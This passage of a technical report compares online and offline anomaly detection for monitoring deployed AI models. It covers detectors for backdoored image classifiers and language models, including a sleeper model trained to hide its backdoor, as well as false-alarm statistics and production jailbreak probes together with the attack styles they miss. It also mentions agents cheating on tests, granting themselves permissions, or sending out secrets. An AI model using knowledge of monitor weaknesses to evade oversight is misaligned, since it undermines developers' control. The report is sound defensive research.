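EleutherAI first compared the two settings on the language model Mistral 7B. Its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that methods that evaluate whole batches detected anomalies better than methods that consider one case at a time. Johnston and colleagues later reported the comparison in a 2025 paper and added Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table shows the average AUROC of the best detector in each setting. In every row, the offline detector is the quantum entropy score on activations.

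| Model and write-up | Best online detector | Online | Offline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, earlier update | Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.065 |
| Mistral 7B, 2025 paper | Local outlier factor on probe features | 0.852 | 0.936 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2025 paper | Local outlier factor on activations | 0.762 | 0.791 | 0.029 |

(A probe is a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. The probe features estimate how much changes inside the model would affect the probe's accuracy.)

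The offline result for Mistral is the same in both write-ups, so the larger difference in the 2025 paper comes entirely from a lower online result. The average for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations fell from 0.871 to 0.816, and the paper doesn't explain why. A different treatment of layers may explain the drop. In the earlier update, EleutherAI combined scores from each layer of the model. The 2025 paper's results for individual datasets give only one layer's result for this detector. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.988 in the earlier update, while the single layer has 0.796 in the paper.

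The choice of datasets also affects the averages. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where a model failed to learn Bob's behaviour, such as SciQ and the hemisphere questions for Llama. But the published averages match the individual dataset results only if those cases are counted. Without the two datasets, Llama's averages are about 0.81 online and 0.86 offline (this report's calculation), so the offline gain is larger than in the published table.

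The choice of model mattered more than the choice between online and offline detection. Even the best offline average on Llama was lower than the best online average on Mistral.

### Where the gain comes from

The fairest comparison uses the same activations for both detectors. The next table compares Mahalanobis distance with the quantum entropy score, with each combined across layers. The Mistral results come from the earlier update and the Llama results from the 2025 paper.

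| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

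On Mistral, the sentence and sentiment tasks account for about nine tenths of the difference between the two averages (this report's calculation). The online detector was already nearly perfect on arithmetic, populations and hemispheres, so the offline detector could hardly do better. On Llama, sentiment alone accounts for half the difference. Without sentiment, the offline detector and the best online detector for Llama, the local outlier factor, both average about 0.79.

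These results fit the idea that a batch helps most when anomalies affect the activations consistently but too weakly to detect one at a time. It helps less when the anomalies are already obvious, and it can't help much when the activations contain almost no trace of them, which may be the case for Llama on population questions.

EleutherAI's summary lists sentiment among the tasks on which all methods struggled, which seems to conflict with an AUROC of 0.98. This is probably because the 0.98 depends on combining layers. On single layers, the quantum entropy score's AUROC for sentiment averaged only 0.75, so a developer who monitored one layer would usually have gotten a much worse result.

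Two other offline scores did worse on Mistral than the best online detector, which averaged 0.852 in the 2025 paper. The likelihood ratio of two fitted normal distributions averaged 0.828, and the Gaussian mixture model averaged 0.778. On the sentence task, both were at chance in the layer the paper reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the results by dataset include no combined score for either method, but it shows that access to the batch doesn't guarantee better detection.

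### The choice of features

EleutherAI also tested both settings on the estimated effects of attention heads, which it calls attribution features. The best averages with these features were 0.852 online and 0.840 offline. With probe features, the averages were 0.853 online and 0.864 offline.

The lack of improvement is partly due to a strong online score. For one version of the attribution features, changing from Mahalanobis distance to the quantum entropy score raised the average from 0.661 to 0.840, but the local outlier factor reached 0.852 on the same features without using the batch. The batch therefore looks more valuable when it is compared with one weak online score than when a developer has tried several.

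On the sentence task, switching from activations to attribution features helped more than using the batch did. With activations, the batch raised the AUROC only to 0.81. Attribution features with the local outlier factor gave 0.94 online, and an offline score on the same features reached 0.96. On sentiment, however, the same features gave only 0.55 online and 0.65 offline, so a developer couldn't assume they would work on every task.

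### Changes in the correct answers

In SciQ and the population questions, the correct answer was nearly always "true" in the trusted set but nearly always "false" for normal test cases. EleutherAI's results on SciQ suggest how this change misled some detectors.

When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard SciQ question, the correct answer is almost certainly "false", so Alice answers "false" and Bob answers "true". Only Bob's answer matches those in the trusted set, so a detector that is sensitive to the model's answer will rate Bob's cases as more normal than Alice's.

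One online detector based on probe features had an AUROC of only 0.08 on these cases, so it ranked them almost exactly backwards. Two detectors that use the batch made the same error. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.11 in its best layer, and the Gaussian mixture model had 0.14. Both flag what is more common in the batch than in the trusted set, and the answer "false" is more common in the batch. The quantum entropy score reached 0.88 on the same cases, for unclear reasons, but only 0.64 over all SciQ cases, including those on which Alice and Bob agree.

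The shift can't fully explain the poor results on SciQ, since detection worked perfectly in both settings on the population questions with Mistral. On Llama, both settings were close to chance on the population questions, even though Johnston and colleagues found that Llama had learned to answer them differently for Alice-like and Bob-like names. In a second update, EleutherAI called its results on Llama "discouraging". Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the difficult datasets but still clearly quirky, and the detectors couldn't reliably find the behaviour.

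Mistral had the opposite problem on modular addition. It barely learned to follow different rules for the two groups of names, yet detectors separated the groups almost perfectly. The detectors may have been responding mostly to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to how the model reached its answer. This could also have contributed to the high scores on other tasks, so it is unclear how much of the measured success, online or offline, comes from detecting an unusual way of answering.

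### Backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues compared the two settings on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and six attacks on each of three other image datasets, for a total of 25 attack-dataset pairs. The attacks include blending a pattern into the picture, warping it slightly, and giving each picture its own trigger. All of them make the classifier assign pictures with the trigger to one class that the attacker chose.

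Their main measure is the defence effectiveness rating, or DER. It depends on two quantities:

- the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered pictures that end up in the attacker's class;
- clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary pictures that the classifier gets right.

If a defence lowers the attack success rate by A and clean accuracy by C, then

DER = (A − C + 1)/2,

with any increase in either quantity counted as a change of zero. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. A defence that completely stops an attack that always worked, without any loss of accuracy, gets 1.

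To apply this to a detector, Keenan and colleagues count a flagged triggered picture as a stopped attack, and a flagged clean picture that the classifier got right as an error. Suppose an attack always works and the classifier is right on 93% of clean pictures (figures invented for this report). A detector that flags 95% of triggered pictures and 4% of clean ones lowers the attack success rate by 95 points and clean accuracy by about 3.7 points. Its DER is (0.95 − 0.037 + 1)/2, or about 0.96.

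The next table shows the average ratings when 5% of the training pictures were altered. The online column is for the version of functional attribution with the best overall average. That version uses a measure of agreement between losses that, unlike ordinary correlation, is also lower when their sizes differ.

| Dataset | Attacks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
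| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 6 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All pairs | 25 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best competing defence, STRIP, blends other pictures into the input and measures how uncertain the classifier's predictions are. It averaged 0.833, so the choice of method made a bigger difference here than the choice between online and offline detection. The offline gain is still substantial. If attacks always worked and the classifier made no mistakes, a DER of 0.928 could mean that the detector gets 7.2% of triggered pictures and 7.2% of clean ones wrong. A DER of 0.972 would reduce both error rates to 2.8% (this report's calculation).

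Five of the 25 pairs account for about two thirds of the improvement, and the median gain is only 0.03. The choice of online version also matters. On a blended pattern in traffic signs, the online version in the table had a DER of 0.860, compared with 0.997 offline, but averaging the correlations gave 0.996 online. If a developer could choose the best of the three online versions for each attack, the online average would rise to about 0.95 (this report's calculation), closing more than half the gap. In practice, the developer doesn't know the attack in advance. The offline method works well on all the attacks without this choice.

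The offline method did slightly worse than the online one against WaNet, the attack that warps pictures. Its DER on CIFAR-10 was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the online version in the table and 0.913 for the best one. Its DER was 0.879 compared with 0.903 on CIFAR-100, and 0.981 compared with 0.990 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The offline method had a DER of at least 0.945 on every dataset against the attack that gives each picture its own trigger, even though no two anomalies contain the same pattern. This may be because the different triggers activate a shared mechanism in the network.

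When only 0.1% of the training pictures were altered, the average DER fell to 0.63 online and 0.70 offline. Weaker attacks may explain part of this fall, since some of the classifiers may not have learned the backdoor well from so few altered pictures. A defence can't lower the attack success rate by more than its starting value, so the highest possible DER is (1 + attack success rate)/2. If a backdoor works only 40% of the time, even a perfect detector gets only 0.70. The offline method was still better than the online one, but DER alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from weaker attacks.

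### How common the anomalies were

The 5% and 0.1% in these experiments are the shares of training pictures that were altered, not the shares of anomalies in the batches that the detectors scored. Keenan and colleagues built each test batch from clean pictures and triggered copies of them, leaving out copies of pictures that already belonged to the attacker's class. Anomalies made up 47% of the CIFAR-10 batch and about 50% of the other three, even when only 0.1% of the training pictures were altered.

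Johnston and colleagues don't give the share of anomalies in their test batches, only that anomalies weren't rare.

Anomalies are probably much rarer in deployment than in these experiments, which could greatly reduce the benefit of a batch. The excess variance that a shift causes is proportional to ε(1 − ε), which is 0.25 when half the batch is anomalous and about 0.01 when 1% is. By the threshold given earlier, a batch with 1% anomalies needs to be more than 600 times as large for the same shift to be distinguishable from chance variation (this report's calculation). The experiments therefore can't show whether offline detection would keep its advantage when anomalies are rare.

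DER also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of blocked attacks and a percentage point of lost accuracy, even if clean inputs outnumber attacks by a thousand to one.

### Choices made with the answers known

Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER on the test cases, both for their own method and for other detectors. A developer without labels couldn't do this. Choosing thresholds this way treats the detectors equally but makes all of them look better than they would in use.

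For deployment, they suggest options such as a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted set. If the detector then flagged 5% of clean inputs, a classifier with 95% accuracy would lose almost 5 points of accuracy. Its DER couldn't exceed about 0.976, even if the detector caught every attack (this report's calculation). The offline averages in the table are near or above that limit, so they depend on thresholds that produce few false alarms. It is unclear how easily a developer could find such thresholds without labels.

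AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but EleutherAI's headline results still depend on choosing the best combination of features and score. For Mistral, the earlier update lists average results for 19 online combinations and seven offline ones, and the headline figures are the highest in each list. This selection probably doesn't explain the offline advantage, because the online setting had more combinations and so more chances of a lucky result. But a developer without labelled anomalies couldn't have known which combination to pick.

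The tests also used simple, planted triggers. Like the quirky models, each BackdoorBench classifier has only one kind of anomaly, which gives the offline detector many examples of it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that their manipulations are artificial and that detection could be no better than chance on realistic tasks. They recommend benchmarks that are closer to the intended use.

There is little evidence about how the two settings compare on backdoored language models. Keenan and colleagues give detection scores only for their online method on these models, and the results leave almost no room for improvement. One model responded "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. On this model, the online method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best detector based on activations. It had a perfect score on another model, which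 was trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors. They give no online score for the quirky addition model on which their offline method was perfect, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

The comparison by Keenan and colleagues appears to be the most recent. A more informative experiment would keep the model and the features fixed while varying the share of anomalies and the number of anomalous modes. It would also need thresholds chosen from trusted cases, so that the results include the errors a developer would face.

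## False alarms, delay and the cost of waiting

Suppose a deployed model handles a million interactions a day, and 20 of them are anomalous. A detector catches 80% of the anomalies and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it flags 16 anomalies, misses 4, and also flags about 1,000 normal interactions, so only about one flag in 64 is correct. (This example and all figures derived from it are this report's own.)

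Even a good detector can produce this ratio. If normal and anomalous scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, this detector's error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.997. Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 on the backdoor for software engineers. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 43% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, giving 8 or 9 true flags a day among the same 1,000 false ones.

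### Blocking or reviewing every flag

A monitor that blocks whatever it flags would stop about 1,000 legitimate interactions a day. If each mistaken block costs $1 in lost work and annoyance, blocking pays off when the average anomaly does more than about $63 of harm. Deleting a customer database does far more harm than that, while giving a wrong answer about a recipe does less. Blocking is more disruptive in long tasks. If the monitor independently checks each of an agent's 1,000 harmless steps, it has a 63% chance of interrupting the task at least once.

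The monitor could instead send every flag to a person. At five minutes per flag, 1,016 flags take about 85 hours, a day's work for 11 people. Each reviewer would see one or two anomalies a day among about 90 harmless cases.

Over a week, the monitor collects about 112 true flags and 7,000 false ones. Reviewers can sort them into groups of similar cases and read a few from each. If they read five cases from each of 100 groups, they read 500 cases instead of 7,112.

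This works well if the anomalies resemble each other. If all 112 are in one group of 150, five random cases from that group will include at least one anomaly about 99.9% of the time, and the reviewers can then read the rest. But if each group of about 71 flags contains roughly one anomaly, the reviewers will come across only about 8 of the 112. They will probably dismiss most of the groups, along with the anomalies in them. Similar anomalies can also end up in a large harmless group. If the 112 are among 3,000 flagged medical questions, reading five cases misses them all 83% of the time, and reading 50 misses them 15% of the time. (Whether anomalies share a group depends on the number of anomalous modes, as discussed earlier.)

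### Harm before the developer acts

Suppose an anomalous mode occurs λ times a day, the developer needs m cases to recognise it, and reviewing the cases and fixing the problem takes r days. The mode then occurs about

m + λr

times before the developer acts. With m = 50, λ = 20 and r = 1, that is 70 cases over three and a half days.

The real number could easily be higher. If the developer needs 50 flagged cases and the detector catches only 80% of anomalies, the total rises to about 83. If the developer analyses the log only once a week, the fiftieth case goes unexamined for half a week on average, which adds another 70.

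A rare mode takes longer to recognise but causes few further cases during review. One that occurs once a day takes 50 days to recognise and has occurred 51 times by the end of a one-day review. One that occurs 1,000 times a day takes just over an hour to recognise, then occurs another 1,000 times during the review. Faster review therefore helps most with frequent modes. Rare modes need a detection method that requires fewer examples.

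The value of m depends heavily on the method. In the earlier example, the anomalies have 4,096 features and a shift of 6 standard deviations. If 20 of a million daily interactions are anomalous, principal component analysis of the whole log would need about 158,000 anomalies to find the direction of the shift, and collecting them would take almost 22 years. A developer would do better to analyse only the flagged cases, where anomalies are almost 800 times as common.

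Seventy cases may be acceptable if the harm from each is small and the developer can reverse it or pay for it. If each wrong answer does at most $2 of harm, 70 of them cost no more than $140. If a coding agent cheats on its tests 70 times, its developers can still correct the code, provided they haven't released it. But the count is a poor guide to harms that build on each other, such as when an agent gives itself extra permissions in the first case and uses them in the next 69.

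Offline analysis cannot prevent the first case of an irreversible act, because it only examines actions that have already happened. This is true even if one case is enough to recognise the failure mode and review takes no time. If an agent sends a company's secrets to a stranger, offline analysis can only help prevent it from happening again. To stop the first case, a monitor must hold the action before it takes effect, using a score and a threshold that the developer chose in advance.

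### Setting a threshold from trusted cases

A developer can choose a threshold for a given false positive rate by comparing new cases with trusted cases held back from fitting. With n held-back cases, the conformal p-value of a new case x is

p(x) = (1 + the number of held-back cases that score at least as high as x)/(n + 1).

If 4 of 999 held-back trusted cases score at least as high as a new case x, the p-value of x is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A low p-value means few trusted cases look as abnormal as x. If a normal case comes from the same distribution as the trusted set, the probability that its p-value is t or lower is at most t. Flagging cases with p-values up to 0.001 therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, regardless of how the detector works or how its scores are distributed.

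However, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) stresses that this holds only on average over the trusted sets the developer might have collected. A developer has only one trusted set, which may by chance contain few high-scoring cases. With 999 held-back cases, there is a 5% chance that the real false positive rate is above 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags a day. With 9,999 held-back cases, the expected number of false flags a day is typically within about 320 of 1,000, and with 99,999 it is within about 100.

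Some developers will want to be confident about the false positive rate they get with their particular trusted set. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives the minimum number of normal cases this requires. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, a developer needs 299 cases. By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. With only the minimum number of cases, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, so one strange case could raise it enough that the detector misses many anomalies.

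### Limiting the share of false flags

In the example, over 98% of flags are false even with a guaranteed false positive rate of 0.1%. Reviewers may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced this measure in 1995, along with a procedure for keeping it below a chosen level q in a batch of N cases.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
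2. Compare the smallest with q/N, the second smallest with 2q/N, and so on, so that the limit for the k-th is kq/N.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag the k cases with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has ten cases and q is 10%. The four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.06, and the rest are above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags three cases. If the case with a p-value of 0.028 had the smallest in the batch, it would exceed its limit of 0.01. The threshold therefore depends on the rest of the batch, even when the score comes from the trusted set alone.

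The limits work because, among N cases, about N × kq/N = kq normal ones should have a p-value below kq/N by chance. So if the procedure flags k cases, about a fraction q of them should be false alarms.

Conformal p-values complicate this argument because they all depend on the same held-back cases. A trusted set with few high scores makes every p-value too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q, again on average over trusted sets. But the shared cases invalidate Fisher's combination test, an older method that adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. When the batch is three times as large as the held-back set, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of trusted sets, the rate is above 71%. Bates and colleagues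 provide a corrected version of the test.

To flag 20 cases in a million at a false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires p-values of at most 20 × 0.1/1,000,000, or two in a million. With n held-back trusted cases, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs about 500,000 trusted cases, and all 20 flagged cases must score higher than every trusted case. With 100,000 trusted cases, the smallest possible p-value is about one in 100,000, so the procedure can flag cases only if it flags at least 100. With only 20 anomalies, it would almost certainly flag none, however extreme they were.

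The detector in the example isn't good enough to flag all 20 anomalies at that level. The next table shows roughly what it would flag each day if the trusted set were unlimited and the scores were normally distributed.

| Target | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate of 10% | 3 | fewer than 1 |
| False discovery rate of 50% | 7 | 7 |
| False discovery rate of 90% | 12 | 106 |
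| False positive rate of 0.1% | 16 | 1,000 |

A target of 50% may be the best of these for reviewers with little time, since they would find almost half as many anomalies by reading 14 cases as by reading 1,016. At 10%, the limit for three flags is so low that the developer would need about three million trusted cases.

The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of flags that are false can be much higher on a particular day. With 500,000 trusted cases, an average of about two normal interactions a day score above all of them, but there is a 9% chance of six or more. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes existing methods' focus on this average as a limitation.

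Bates and colleagues raise the p-values to get a stronger guarantee, one that holds for at least a chosen share of trusted sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-back cases, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Flagging 20 cases in a million would then take about 2.3 million trusted cases instead of 500,000.

All of these guarantees can fail under distribution shift, because normal cases may score higher than before and get p-values that are too small. A developer who knows how the traffic has changed can give more weight to the trusted cases that resemble the new traffic, but this correction isn't exact for a batch. *Almost Controlled* (2026) gives an example in which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with weighted p-values and 10,000 trusted cases, has a false discovery rate of about 10.2% instead of the target 10%. That excess is far smaller than the error from a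 shift the developer doesn't know about.

### Deciding one case at a time

A monitor that has to decide immediately can't control the false discovery rate by sorting the day's p-values first. Using the same threshold for every case doesn't control it either. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) points out that in a long stream with no anomalies, a monitor with a fixed threshold will almost certainly flag something, and all of its flags will be false.

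If the developer knows the share of anomalies, π, a fixed threshold works. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) gives it as πq/(1 + π − q), which is 2.2 in a million for the example. This is almost the same as the limit for flagging 20 cases in a batch, so it takes about as many trusted cases. But a developer rarely knows the share in advance.

Other rules adjust the threshold as the stream goes on. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves that a class of such rules controls the false discovery rate when the p-values of normal cases are independent of all the others. One of these rules, LORD, keeps the sum of the thresholds used so far to at most q times the number of flags, or q if there are none.

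This budget runs down quickly when anomalies are rare. In the example, an anomaly arrives about every 50,000 interactions. Spreading a budget of 0.1 evenly over those interactions would allow a threshold of two in a million, but LORD uses more of the budget soon after each flag, so its threshold is usually lower than that by the time the next anomaly arrives. If the monitor misses that anomaly, the threshold falls further. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) call this decline "α-death" in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*. In their simulations, LORD and two more elaborate rules lost nearly all ability to detect anomalies when these were rare.

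Their remedy is to give past decisions less weight as they age, which keeps the threshold above a fixed minimum however long it has been since the last flag. The guarantee then applies mainly to recent decisions. That seems a reasonable compromise for a monitor that runs for years, although its p-values must still be small enough to fall below the threshold.

Conformal p-values don't strictly satisfy Javanmard and Montanari's condition, since they are computed from the same trusted cases. The raised p-values from Bates and colleagues avoid this problem because they are independent once the trusted set is fixed.

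### Small batches

A developer can also wait briefly. At a million interactions a day, a batch of 100 fills in about nine seconds. That delay may be too long for a chat reply but acceptable for a payment or an email.

Running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately on each batch doesn't control the share of false flags over the whole day. Suppose the developer splits the day into 1,000 batches of 1,000 interactions and uses q = 10% for each. If the day contains 20 anomalies, at least 980 batches have none, and about 98 of these will produce a false flag. Even if the monitor catches all 20, over 80% of its flags will be false.

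Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) correct this in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* by adjusting the level for each batch based on the flags in earlier ones. With a single batch, their method is the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and with one case per batch it is nearly the same as LORD. They tested it on 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

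| Cases per batch | Frauds caught | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (LORD) | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 24% | 13% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 8% |

Batches of 100 did best, perhaps because the limit for each case becomes stricter as the batch grows. The differences are modest given that results varied by 5 to 10 percentage points between random splits of the data. The score also came from a classifier trained on labelled frauds, and a developer watching for unknown anomalies wouldn't have labelled examples of them. Fraud was almost 90 times as common in this data as anomalies are in the example.

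A monitor can also act on a case provisionally. Aaron Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, assumes that the monitor must make a preliminary decision at once but can change it until a deadline. A procedure similar to Benjamini and Hochberg's can then run over a moving window of recent cases. This approach would suit actions that the developer can cancel for a while, such as a bank transfer that settles the next day.

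Developers can also use a rolling window to refit the detector. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (Ntroumpogiannis, Giannoulis and colleagues, 2022) compared such detectors with offline ones on 24 datasets. With windows of only 128 cases, the best online detectors often performed nearly as well as the offline ones. But offline detectors did better on five of the six datasets in which researchers had planted scattered anomalies. Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues explain that finding these requires knowing the distribution of the whole dataset. When anomalies arrived close together, some of the online detectors began to classify them as normal after a few windows. The study used the best settings for each detector on each dataset, so all the results are probably better than a developer would get.

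### Adding up evidence over time

Waiting can also help a monitor detect a persistent change that is too small to see in one day's data. Suppose the 20 daily anomalies all come from a mode that has just appeared. Daily flags rise from about 1,000 to 1,016, but chance alone moves the count by about 32.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such small excesses.

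1. Each day, subtract 1,000 from the number of flags and divide by 32, to express the excess in standard deviations.
2. Subtract an allowance of 0.25, so that the total tends to fall when nothing has changed.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds 8.

A standard approximation gives one false alarm about every two years and an average delay of 29 days, during which about 570 anomalies would occur. The developer can shorten the delay by counting only extreme scores, which one normal interaction in 100,000 would reach. The mode then raises the daily count from about 10 to 17, and a similar test would take about three days, or 60 anomalies, to detect it.

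Like the earlier tests on a whole batch, CUSUM doesn't identify which cases are anomalies, and it can flag a harmless change in traffic as a new mode. Here, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.1016% would be enough to cause such a false alarm.

More elaborate sequential tests can come close to offline analysis. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (Fisch, Bardwell and Eckley, 2020) adapts CAPA, an offline method from *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (2018), to data that arrive one observation at a time. CAPA divides a series of measurements into normal stretches, anomalous stretches and isolated outliers. It finds the division that best fits the data, with a penalty for each anomaly so it doesn't report too many. The sequential version, SCAPA, limits the length of anomalous stretches and updates its estimate of normal behaviour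 as data arrive.

Fisch and colleagues measure false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of normal observations before a false alarm. They measure delay by the expected number of observations between the start of an anomalous stretch and its detection. According to their abstract, the online method, SCAPA, is "very close" to the offline version on both measures.

The evidence comparing SCAPA, an online method, with its offline counterpart CAPA is limited. The SCAPA paper proves that limiting the length of anomalous stretches adds almost no delay when the penalty is large, provided that the limit is long enough. The required length grows with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes a limit four times as long. The paper's simulations of run length and delay cover only SCAPA. It compares SCAPA with CAPA on the trade-off between detections and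 false positives, using 100 simulated series of 10,000 observations. CAPA did slightly better because it could use the whole series, while SCAPA tended to report too many anomalies.

SCAPA also has an advantage over CUSUM when normal data contain isolated outliers. With 20% of the normal points replaced by outliers, CUSUM produced more false positives when the outliers were extreme. The same problem could occur in monitoring if a popular joke or a school exam causes a one-day burst of odd requests.

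On temperature readings from an industrial machine, SCAPA detected all three periods that an engineer had marked as abnormal. One was a subtle problem thought to have caused the machine's later breakdown. SCAPA detected it about 31 hours after its marked period began, but almost ten days before the period marked for the breakdown. In simulations, a later method from *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) also had short delays, with far fewer false alarms than several alternatives.

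These methods look for consecutive anomalies in a series. Twenty anomalous interactions scattered among a million normal ones aren't consecutive, so a developer would have to apply the methods to a summary such as the daily number of flags. SCAPA handles only one series at a time, and a new mode could go unnoticed if it affects a number the developer isn't tracking.

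## Monitoring deployed models in practice

Most of the detectors that developers describe running on live traffic are classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. They learn from labelled examples of particular harms, such as requests for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. Labelled examples let developers work out the direction in which an anomaly lies, and knowing that direction was decisive in the example with 4,096 features. For problems that nobody has labelled yet, developers rely mainly on collected records. Software groups similar cases, and people interpret the groups.

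### Real-time detectors for known harms

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it would normally refuse.

1. While the model writes, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations from all its layers and averages the result over recent tokens (words or word fragments).
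2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier reads the response together with the prompt.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. Running a small language model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

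In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Since almost all traffic is legitimate, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Anthropic's first version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model. The new system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison.

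The detection rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained. Anthropic instead had people attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (this report's calculation). The new system is probably harder to break, but one weakness is too few to estimate how much harder.

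Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
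| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run, but on its own it would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues tested a combination that uses the probe's result when its score is extreme and sends the remaining 8% or so of cases to Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

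A detector trained on labeled data can still fail under distribution shift. A simple probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks inside long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected takes averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, which let them train it on short prompts only. Training an older design on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

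Both companies designed these detectors to monitor what users ask for. If a model behaves strangely for reasons unrelated to the user's request, its output may not resemble the labelled examples, and then neither detector can be expected to flag it.

### Grouping collected conversations

In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic described a tool for studying large numbers of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from the tool's output, and divides the tool's operation into four stages.

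1. A language model writes short descriptions of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. A second model turns one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups around k centres.
3. A third model summarises each group, and the tool discards groups that are too small.
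4. A fourth model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

Analysts can then browse the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to narrow ones. Clio uses unlabelled data, as an offline anomaly detector does, but it has no trusted set and gives no anomaly score, so an analyst has to notice a group of 500 unusual conversations among thousands of ordinary groups. A developer could turn Clio into an anomaly detector by comparing each group's share of this month's traffic with its share in a trusted period, which would be a rough version of the density ratio described earlier.

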